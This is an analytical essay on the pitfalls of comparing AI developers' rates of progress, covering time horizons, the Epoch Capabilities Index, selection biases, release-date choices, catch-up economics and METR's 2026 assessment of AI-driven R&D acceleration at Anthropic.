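But even with a meaningful unit, we have to choose whether to compare differences or ratios. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and later put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Lewis points out that this one step, measured in hours, was larger than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI it was 5.4 points, compared with the 30 points Anthropic gained between Claude 2 and Opus 4.5. An employer who wants to hand over as much work as possible might reasonably count hours, while a forecaster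 who thinks each doubling is about as hard as the last would count doublings.

The result also depends on how reliable the model has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that if METR requires success on 80% of attempts instead of 50%, the model's horizon drops to 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Opus 4.5 set a record at the 50% threshold but was hardly an advance at 80%. Because the two thresholds can rank models differently, no rescaling converts one into the other.

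Critics also question how well the hours measure the ability to do real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's human timings come from a small, biased sample and that its tasks are unrealistic. For example, none of the tasks involves working with anyone else, and a computer must be able to score the answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with OpenAI's own data on research tasks inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. So the hours are a natural unit for software tasks with checkable answers, but a weaker guide to work in general.

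OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as another scale for comparing developers. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The published figures in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The ECI puts them 28 points apart, because most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later stages of training. Perplexity also varies with the data and with how a developer splits text into pieces, which makes companies difficult to compare.

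### What goes into the index

Rescaling with an increasing function can't make two different scores equal, but changing an index's contents can. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra became a tie. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists both models at 53 on their highest settings.

The new tests help explain the change. In one of them, a set of business workflows called AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 69%. In another, AA-Briefcase, which tests long pieces of office work, Astra was rated about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based on head-to-head comparisons. The two versions of the index measure different mixtures of skills, so neither is wrong, and Astra is better at the second mixture than at the first.

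Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the version of the index built from software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra's 170 on the mathematics version is a record. The right index for comparing the two companies depends on what someone wants the models to do.

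The weights given to subjects in an index affect rates of improvement as well as rankings. Suppose developer A gains 12 points in software and 4 in mathematics in a year, and developer B gains 6 and 8. If the two subjects count equally, A gains 8 points and B gains 7. If mathematics counts for three-quarters of the index, A gains 6 and B gains 7.5. The choice of weights, unlike the choice between hours and doublings, can also change a lag, because it can change which of the leader's models the follower has matched.

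In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, go further and reject the idea of one continuous record. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, because its makers design it to distinguish between the models of the time, and it stops doing so as developers improve their models. They divide language models into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), and use different benchmarks for each. For the early scaling era, they use four benchmarks, including grade-school word problems and short programming exercises, to compare Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

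They found that the gap between open-weight and closed models opens at the start of each era and then closes. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. This result measures time, so stretching the score scale can't produce it. The team also ran most of the tests itself, with the open-weight models set up as they would have been at release. But three eras give only two comparisons, and the team chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. The first closed model of an era is also an easier target than the best closed model on a given date. Epoch AI measures the lag against the current frontier, and its average hardly changed between 2023–2025 and early 2026.

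### When old scores change

The ECI's scores for old models shift as new test results come in, and even a small shift can change a lag. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. Here is how its lag changes between two versions of Epoch AI's data:

| Version | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | Score gap | Lag, strict rule | Lag, 1-point tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 144.60 | 146.76 | 2.16 | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
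| May 2026 | 146.46 | 147.27 | 0.81 | 7.5 months | 3.8 months |

In the Epoch AI table from December 2025, OpenAI's o3 is more than 1 point ahead of DeepSeek's V3.2. V3.2 would therefore have last matched the American frontier just before o3's release on 16 April 2025, 229 days before V3.2 was released.

In the later version, V3.2 is less than 1 point behind o3, which counts as a tie, so we have to check the models released after o3. Claude Opus 4 (143.37) and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.72) both score lower than o3. Grok 4, released on 9 July, scores 147.43, which is 0.97 above V3.2 and so also a tie. GPT-5, released on 7 August, is the first to lead V3.2 by more than 1 point. It scores 150 and came out 116 days before V3.2.

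The lag halves even though DeepSeek's model and its release date are the same. If Grok 4's score were 0.04 points higher, it would no longer tie, and the lag would be 4.8 months. The strict rule gives 7.5 months in both versions because V3.2 stays below o3, but it is just as sensitive to small score changes when two scores are nearly equal, as with GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.

Re-estimation can reverse the order of two models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was 0.7 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 in the December version and 1.5 behind in the May version. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points in December and trailed it by 0.3 in May. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150 points, any change in GPT-5.2's score also changes OpenAI's rate of improvement. Over the 126 days between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI gained 2.0 points in the December version and 3.7 in the May version, or 5.9 and 10.8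 points a year.

Some scores change between versions of the index because of decisions about what counts as one model. In December 2025 Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3 and its update from three months later a single score of 136.5. The May version separates them, at 133.1 and 137.2. As a result, the improvement from the original V3 to R1, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, rises from 2.8 points to 6.7. Anyone comparing rates of improvement should take all the scores from one version of the index and note its date.

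### How a full benchmark makes rivals look equal

Saturation can make a follower appear to catch up when it isn't. In this example, two developers improve by the same amount every year and the follower is always exactly one year behind. Their scores on a benchmark follow the S-shaped curve used for the ECI:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 1 year |
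| 2 | 27% | 5% | 22 points | 1 year |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 1 year |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 1 year |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 4 points | 1 year |

The leader seems to pull away for two years and then lose almost all of its lead. The follower gains more between years 3 and 4 (46 points to the leader's 22) only because the leader runs out of questions to get right. This ceiling could explain part of the cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe, at least where they compare scores.

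Lags are safer, but they fail once both developers reach 100%. The benchmark then gives different capabilities the same score, so the proof that lags stay the same when the scale changes no longer applies. They fail earlier if the scores contain error or the tie rule is generous. For example, treating scores within 5 points as tied would make the two developers equal in year 5 and cut the lag from a year to zero.

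Leading models now score at or near the maximum on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's next model can gain at most 2 percentage points on that tier of FrontierMath, while a rival at 60% could gain up to 40.

The time horizon is also close to its ceiling, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that plenty of room remains if METR requires 80% success instead of 50%. A stricter threshold does postpone the ceiling, but it also measures something slightly different, and every earlier model's time horizon would have to be recalculated.

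The other solution is to use harder tasks, which are expensive because people have to be timed on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. With too few long tasks, the uncertainty ranges are wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. Such data can show a trend over several years, but not which of two developers improved faster in the last six months.

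The full title of METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and open-ended work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' new tests for AI systems useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, the length of the checkable tasks that models can complete kept growing exponentially.

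Both kinds of task can miss improvement when used to compare developers. The best models are close to the ceiling on checkable tasks, which hides the leader's latest gains. Every model is at the floor on test design, so a developer could improve a great deal before its score moved.

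## What do public records leave out?

Even a benchmark on which the best models score far below the maximum measures only the models that somebody tests. Developers choose which models to release and which results to publish, and testers choose which of those models to score. Each choice biases comparisons between developers, though not always in the same direction.

### Missing first models

xAI's record on the ECI begins with Grok-2, which had 130.4 points in December 2024. Seven months later Grok 4 had 147.4, a rate of about 30 points a year. But xAI had released Grok-1 in November 2023, and that model has no index score. Suppose it would have scored 115, about the level of GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2-70B. xAI's rate from Grok-1 to Grok 4 would then be 19 points a year.

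Leaving out Grok-1 makes xAI's progress look faster unless the model would have scored below about 98. A score that low seems unlikely, since Llama 2-13B, a small model that Meta released four months before Grok-1, has 105.3. DeepSeek's rate is probably too high as well. Its first scored model was a programming specialist, and if the index underrates that model, part of DeepSeek's 33-point rise over the next six months isn't real.

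Countries' records can also leave out earlier models. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models uses data from 2023 onwards, so the first model from each country counts as a record only because the data contain nothing earlier. The first American model is Meta's LLaMA-65B, with 108.8 points in February 2023. OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT since November 2022, and Epoch AI gives a later version of it 116.6 points, so LLaMA-65B was probably never the best American model.

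Keeping it on the list would have shortened some lags. Alibaba released Qwen-14B, which has 112.4 points, on 28 September 2023. If LLaMA-65B were the only American model listed before GPT-4, American developers would appear to have first passed Qwen-14B's score with GPT-4 in March 2023, a lag of 6.5 months. If the first GPT-3.5 was about as good as the version that Epoch AI scored, they had passed it by the end of November 2022, and the lag was at least 9.9 months. These figures are rough because the two scores come from different versions of the index.

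Keeping the first Chinese model, Baichuan1-7B, would cause the opposite error and make the score gap too wide. This small model scored 89.8 points, and Chinese developers could probably do better in June 2023. Dropping both models, as Epoch AI does, removes the most doubtful entries but can't recover the missing months.

### Companies that never appear

Testers also decide which developers have a record. Epoch AI tries to cover as many models as it can, but concentrates on those that could plausibly be at the frontier. Its staff acknowledge, in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that coverage of smaller models is patchier. Two start-ups, Inflection AI and Reka AI, each have a model in Epoch AI's data with no index score. A company that gives up before it finishes a model doesn't appear at all.

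Leaving weaker models out of public records causes an error that statisticians call survivorship bias. Suppose five companies start on the same day, and two years later their best models score 95, 105, 115, 125 and 135 points. If testers only evaluate models above 120, the two visible companies average 130, while all five average 115. A prediction for a sixth company based on the visible records would be 15 points too high.

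The bias is probably stronger for recent starters, because the score a model needs to attract testers rises with the frontier. Models from 2023 with about 100 points, such as MosaicML's MPT-30B, have index scores, but a new company's 100-point model would interest few testers in 2026. The data therefore include weak companies from 2023 but not those from 2026, which makes late starters look faster than early ones even if they aren't.

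Including Mistral changes the picture of the 2023 generation. The French developer started in April 2023, between xAI's registration and DeepSeek's founding. Its first scored model had 111.4 points that September, well above DeepSeek's first. By July 2024 Mistral was less than five months behind the frontier's trend line. But at the end of May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 had 134.9 points, while DeepSeek's best model had 141.8 and xAI's had 140.7. By February 2026 Mistral was almost 18 months behind the trend.

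Some of Mistral's decline may be due to missing data, since Epoch AI lists an August 2025 update of Mistral Medium without a score. But a 2026 estimate of how quickly the start-ups of 2023 had risen would have left out Mistral, which fell back, if it covered only xAI and DeepSeek.

Meta also fell back, until Muse Spark brought it close to the frontier again. If we choose the companies near the frontier in July 2024 and follow them forward, the group includes Mistral and Meta, and both lose more than a year relative to the frontier. If we choose the companies near the frontier in May 2026 and look back, the group leaves out Mistral, and Meta looks like a success. The first method is better for judging a newcomer's prospects because it picks the companies before anyone knows how they did.

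### Announced in December, released in April

Even a model that testers have scored can enter the record on more than one date. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The choice changes how long Moonshot took to pass it with Kimi K2.5, which came out on 27 January 2026:

| Date used for o3 | Moonshot's lag when it passed o3 |
|---|---|
| Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 13.2 months |
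| Release, 16 April 2025 | 9.4 months |

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one it had announced in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, tested both. According to its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December preview solved 76% of the first puzzle set on its cheaper setting and 88% without a limit on computing power. The April model solved 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the 88% run used 172 times as much computation as the cheaper one.

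OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and that the public model would have less computing power per question. It had also tuned the public model for chat and other products. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that OpenAI claimed more than 25% for the preview on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in December, while Epoch AI measured about 10% for the public model in April. The test had also changed in between.

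Epoch AI's score of 147.3 points for o3 is for the April model. Counting from December pairs that score with the date of the preview, a different model whose score on the index is unknown.

Grok 3 also differed from its presentation when it reached outside developers in April 2025. According to AIN's *Elon Musk's xAI makes its flagship Grok 3 model available via API* (2025), users found that the April version could take in about 97,500 words at a time, less than xAI had stated when it presented the model in February.

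Developers publish most open-weight models when they announce them. Using announcement dates instead of release dates would therefore move many closed models earlier and leave most open ones where they are, which would make open-weight developers look further behind.

Epoch AI's tables have separate columns for the date of the exact version and the date of publication, and the publication date can be misleading. It dates the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to May 2024, when OpenAI released the original, so anyone who used it would credit OpenAI with the update's score six months early. The version date can also be wrong. One row in the December 2025 table dates the September 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 to September 2024, which would put a Chinese model 10 points above the American frontier a week before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Another row has the correct date, and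 Epoch AI had fixed the mistake by May 2026.

A model's release date can also vary by country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, starts from the fact that some models reached Europe late or never. The earliest release date anywhere is the sensible one to use when comparing developers.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer usually has a model for some time before it releases it. If the leader holds its models back for h_L months and the follower holds its own for h_F months, then:

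public lag = laboratory lag + h_F − h_L

The laboratory lag is the time between the two developers reaching the same score internally. If the laboratory lag is nine months, and the follower holds models for one month before release while the leader holds them for four, the lag in the public record is six months.

In 2026 Anthropic documented an unusually long delay in making a model public. Its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. On 7 April Anthropic published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, but gave only a small group of cyber defence partners access to the model. The model could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic said its formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the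 model.

The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. This gap is not an exact measure of how long Anthropic held one model, because Fable 5 is a new model and Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available.

During those months the public record included only Anthropic's weaker models. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and scored 156.2 points. A week later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, the highest of the two companies' standard models. By then Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, so the two-point gap is weak evidence of which company had the better model internally.

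Fable 5's release didn't make all of the hidden ability measurable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic blocks Fable 5's answers in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity, and that the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. This affects fewer than 5% of sessions, but a cybersecurity benchmark would consist largely of such requests, so its score might partly reflect Opus 4.8's ability.

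Epoch AI says that closed developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its four-month estimate of the lag for open-weight models may be too low. It is less clear how long open-weight developers wait before releasing their models. They have a reason to wait because they can't add safeguards to a model once people have downloaded it, but most of them are trying to catch up and so also have a reason to publish quickly. If they do publish sooner than closed developers, the public lag is shorter than the real one.

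A constant delay between building and releasing models shifts a developer's public record later without changing its rate of improvement, but a change in the delay does affect that rate. Suppose a leading developer improves by 14 points a year internally and, over one year, cuts its delay from six months to two. Its public record then covers 16 months of progress in 12 months, a gain of about 19 points. The developer would appear to speed up by a third, and its apparent rate would return to 14 points a year once the delay stopped shrinking. Outsiders can rarely check for this, although METR has used some of Anthropic's internal models to estimate that company's pace.

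### Scores from the developers themselves

The current version of the ECI uses 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as the grade-school maths word problems of GSM8K, so the index depends more on developers' reports for its early years than for recent ones.

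A developer can leave out its bad results or choose favourable test settings. AIN notes that xAI faced accusations of manipulating Grok 3's benchmark results. If developers exaggerated their early scores, their later progress looks slower than it was. A company whose record begins after independent testing became common would then have an advantage in a comparison of rates of progress.

Overstating a score by a few points causes a larger error near the top of the scale than in the middle. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, for a test with a slope of 1, reporting 90% for a true 87% raises the estimated capability by 0.30 units, while reporting 53% for a true 50% raises it by 0.12. These figures assume that the estimate rests on a single test. Epoch AI reduces the problem by combining developers' reports with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as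 well as good ones.

The evidence of exaggeration is weak, at least on one test. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, with its own measurements:

| Model | Published | Epoch AI's own test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
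| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 48.6% | 51.3% |

Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but none by a statistically significant amount, and the average difference is 0.7 percentage points. The Mistral figure came from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. Because of noise, the check could detect only errors of at least about 4 to 6 points. All eight models date from July 2024 or later, so the comparison can't show whether the scores from 2023 were reliable.

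Independent tests need correcting too. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest, so Epoch AI rescales the old scores. If a model has results on both versions, Epoch AI uses only those from the second.

### Unequal test conditions

Two models can be run on the same test under very different conditions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that the largest differences on programming tests come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, while each developer's own product better shows what its model can do. Testing one model in a standard scaffold and another in its developer's product therefore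 favours the second.

Having more attempts gives a similar advantage. For each benchmark, the ECI takes a model's best result across all settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, so a model tested at more settings has more chances to do well. Leading closed models tend to get more of these tests. GPT-5.2, for example, has results at four levels of reasoning effort. Some of the gain from extra settings is real, because more reasoning usually helps. But if four settings are equally good and each result has a typical random error of 3 points, the best of the four will be about 3 points too high on average, while a single result has no such bias.

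Runs at demanding settings can also fail. When ARC Prize ran o3 at high effort, the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of those 37 right, but the quickest answers were also the most accurate, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. A less careful tester could have published the 82% as a record.

Open-weight models have a different problem, since anyone can run them and some companies run them badly. Epoch AI tested several on GPQA Diamond using different companies' servers and got different scores for the same model. Some servers cut answers short, and others refused requests when they were busy. Amazon's service didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so OpenAI's open-weight model performed the same at all three levels. The experiment exaggerates the effect on the index because it counted persistent errors as wrong answers,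 which Epoch AI normally avoids in its published scores.

Hosts also did worse with GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than with older ones such as Qwen3. Simon Willison, a software developer, explains that AI companies tend to release open models with loose instructions for a single platform and leave outsiders to get them working on others. If a host gets the format for calling outside tools slightly wrong, a capable model can fail. Testers want results soon after release, when these faults are most common, so a new open-weight model's first scores may be too low.

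Here are the main omissions and unequal conditions, with the usual direction of each error:

| Omission | Direction of bias | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's weak first models | Usually makes a late starter's rate too high | Estimate the missing scores from other published results |
| Models from before the data begin | Can make the leader's early frontier too low and the lag too short | Drop the first entries or extend the data |
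| Companies that failed | Makes late starters look faster | List companies when they start and follow them all |
| Companies that fell back | Makes newcomers' progress look steadier | Choose the group at the start of the period |
| The gap between announcement and release | Announcement dates make open-weight followers look further behind | Use the date when outsiders could first use the tested version |
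| Unreleased models | Probably makes lags behind closed leaders too short | Add dates of internal use where companies disclose them |
| Independent checks on early scores | May make early scores too high and later rates too low | Retest old models |
| Equal settings and numbers of attempts | Favours models with more tests or better scaffolds | Compare at one fixed setting |
| Reliable hosting for open-weight models | Makes new open-weight models look weaker | Check against the developer's own service and retest later |

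## Is a faster-improving developer only catching up?

If a follower's record is complete and fairly tested and still rises faster than the leader's, the follower's researchers may be better, or they may have an easier job because the leader has already found out which methods work. Economists faced the same ambiguity when some poor countries began to grow faster than rich ones.

A follower is catching up if it improves faster than the leader, and accelerating if it improves faster than it did before. A follower that has always gained 15 points a year while the leader gained 10 is catching up without accelerating. One that goes from 10 points a year to 20 is accelerating, though perhaps only because it has begun to copy the leader.

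### The advantage of coming second

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* gives the classic account of catch-up growth. A country that industrializes late can import the newest machines and methods, which other countries spent decades developing. The larger its backlog of unadopted technology, the faster it can grow once it starts. Russian industry, one of his main examples, grew by about 8% a year in the 1890s. Latecomers still had to raise the money, which came largely from big banks in Germany and from the state in Russia.

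Many poor countries never caught up, however, and Moses Abramovitz tried to explain why in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986). In his account, being behind gives a country only the potential for fast growth. To use it, the country needs what he called social capability, meaning educated people and institutions that can run large modern businesses. How fast it catches up also depends on how easily knowledge crosses borders, how freely workers and money can move into new industries, and how much the country invests. He added that as the gap closes, a country has fewer outdated methods left to replace, so its growth slows towards the leader's.

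For AI developers, the backlog includes published network designs, models that anyone can download and chips that didn't exist when the leader began. A follower also knows that a result is possible before it spends money trying to achieve it. It can train its model on text from a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Skilled staff, chips and money are the counterpart of social capability. DeepSeek and xAI had all three. Mistral started in the same year and could draw on the same backlog, but it fell far behind.

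### How quickly old results become cheap

The size of this advantage can be estimated from the computation that goes into training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asks how fast the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis index:

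1. Choose a capability level, such as 30 points on the index.
2. Go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reached the level with less computation than any model before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the computation against the release date. The slope gives the yearly reduction.
4. Repeat this for other levels and combine the slopes.

The median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year in the computation needed to match a given model. An average that gives more weight to the levels with more data is 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. At those rates, the computation needed halves every two to three months.

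Earlier estimates were much lower. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a threefold reduction a year, using data from 2012 to 2023 and counting only improvements to pretraining. The paper behind the ECI, which has the same first author, estimated about sixfold. This table shows what each rate would mean for a follower matching a leader's model 7 or 12 months after its release. Seven months was the average lag of Chinese models in Epoch AI's comparison.

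| Yearly reduction | Share of the leader's computation needed after 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 53% | 33% |
| 6-fold | 35% | 17% |
| 16-fold | 20% | 6% |
| 60-fold | 9% | 2% |

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. MIRI counts everything that makes an old result cheaper, including distillation and better training after the pretraining stage. The ECI paper tries to isolate how much better methods would improve models if computation stayed the same. It assumes that

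capability = k × log(computation) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. The paper works out k from 12 of Meta's Llama models, whose methods are similar within each generation, and then tracks how b rises over time. Its appendix also tries the more direct approach that MIRI later used. The reductions there ran from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, and the paper called the method quite unreliable.

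A reader of the full MIRI analysis objected that two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Both are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for less efficient methods, so any later model that matched them would look unusually efficient. The reader suggested estimating catch-up with Grok or Llama separately from catch-up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The slopes also varied suspiciously, from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another.

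The author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16. At levels that neither model had affected, the reductions ranged from 16-fold to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the estimates were too high, because later models get more tuning for benchmarks and are more likely to have been trained on the questions. Reasoning models are a further problem because they reduce training compute by using more compute for each answer.

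Grok 3 shows how the method can mislead. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later, at the same level on the index but with far less estimated computation. That difference is too large to be explained by a week of improvement in AI training methods.

By the end of the exchange, the author and the critic had similar forecasts. The author expected the computation needed to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200, and the critic's forecast for one particular level implied a 13-fold reduction. After 14 months, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the computation, which is a 14-fold reduction a year. So the threefold estimate is probably too low for catching up, while the 60-fold estimate depends on a few extreme slopes.

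### Why a follower can rise faster and then stop

Cheaper matching doesn't by itself make a follower rise faster than the leader. If both developers increase their training computation by the same factor every year, the follower settles at a constant lag:

lag in years = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

R is the leader's computation divided by the follower's on the same date, g is the factor by which both grow each year, and a is the factor by which the computation needed to match an old result falls each year. The formula comes from working out how old a leader's model must be before the follower has enough computation to match it. Each year of age divides the computation needed by g × a, because the leader used g times less computation a year earlier and methods have since improved by a factor of a.

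If a follower has a twentieth of the leader's computation, and g is 5 and a is 16, the lag is ln(20) / ln(80), or 0.68 years (about eight months). The lag stays constant as long as that ratio holds.

Now suppose that the follower began the year with a four-hundredth of the leader's computation and raised money to buy more chips. Its lag falls from 16 months to 8 during the year, so in 12 months it makes the progress that took the leader 20. It improved about 1.7 times as fast as the leader did over the same range of capability, without changing its methods. Once it stops gaining on the leader in computation, it returns to the leader's pace. This is a small example of Abramovitz's self-limiting process. A young company's rapid improvement may therefore reflect the money it raised more than the quality of its research.

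### When noise looks like convergence

Some apparent catching up is only measurement error. In this example, four imaginary developers all start with a true score of 130 and improve by exactly 15 points in a year. The test scores each developer 4 points too high or too low each year, and the errors in the two years are unrelated.

| Developer | First score | Score a year later | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
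| A | 126 | 141 | 15 |
| B | 126 | 149 | 23 |
| C | 134 | 141 | 7 |
| D | 134 | 149 | 15 |

A and B, the low starters, gained 19 points on average, while C and D gained 11. All four developers are equally capable throughout, but these gains make A and B look as if they are catching up. A and B started low only because of bad luck, and there was no reason to expect the same bad luck again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed in the 19th century that the children of very tall parents were, on average, closer to ordinary height.

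If we sort the same four developers by their final scores, the stronger ones seem to be increasing their lead instead. B and D finished high and gained 19 points on average, while A and C finished low and gained 11. Milton Friedman made this point about countries in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992), arguing that the proper test of convergence is whether the spread between them shrinks over time. The spread in the table doesn't shrink, since the scores are 8 points apart in both years. Danny Quah's *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993) showed more formally that poor countries can grow faster on average while the distribution of incomes never narrows.

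AI records are vulnerable to the regression fallacy because developers' first scores, such as DeepSeek's, are among the least certain. Friedman's test checks for this by asking whether the spread within a group shrinks over time. In September 2025, OpenAI had 150 points, Anthropic had 144 and DeepSeek had 142. A year later they had 166, 164 and 155. The distance between the top and the bottom grew from 8 points to 11, so the group did not converge. Anthropic closed most of its gap with OpenAI, while DeepSeek fell further behind. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but Anthropic's rise, at least, needs a more specific explanation than followers' tendency to catch up.

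### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic also has the best-documented claim to have accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research. METR staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October.

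METR had far more evidence than outsiders who compare public scores. According to its summary, as quoted by thezvi, it saw scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, figures on how efficient Anthropic's methods had become, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable. Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

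Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, as they did during it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is a twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3, but this covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually check.

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October.

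METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Computation may still have contributed to the gains, but if Anthropic's training runs grew by the same factor each year before and after October 2025, that growth would have raised its scores equally in both periods and couldn't explain the steeper slope afterward. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this very uncertain. It gave little weight to Slack polls in which staff said the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

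According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company told investors it might soon meet. Progress that came from copying OpenAI would not count toward it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

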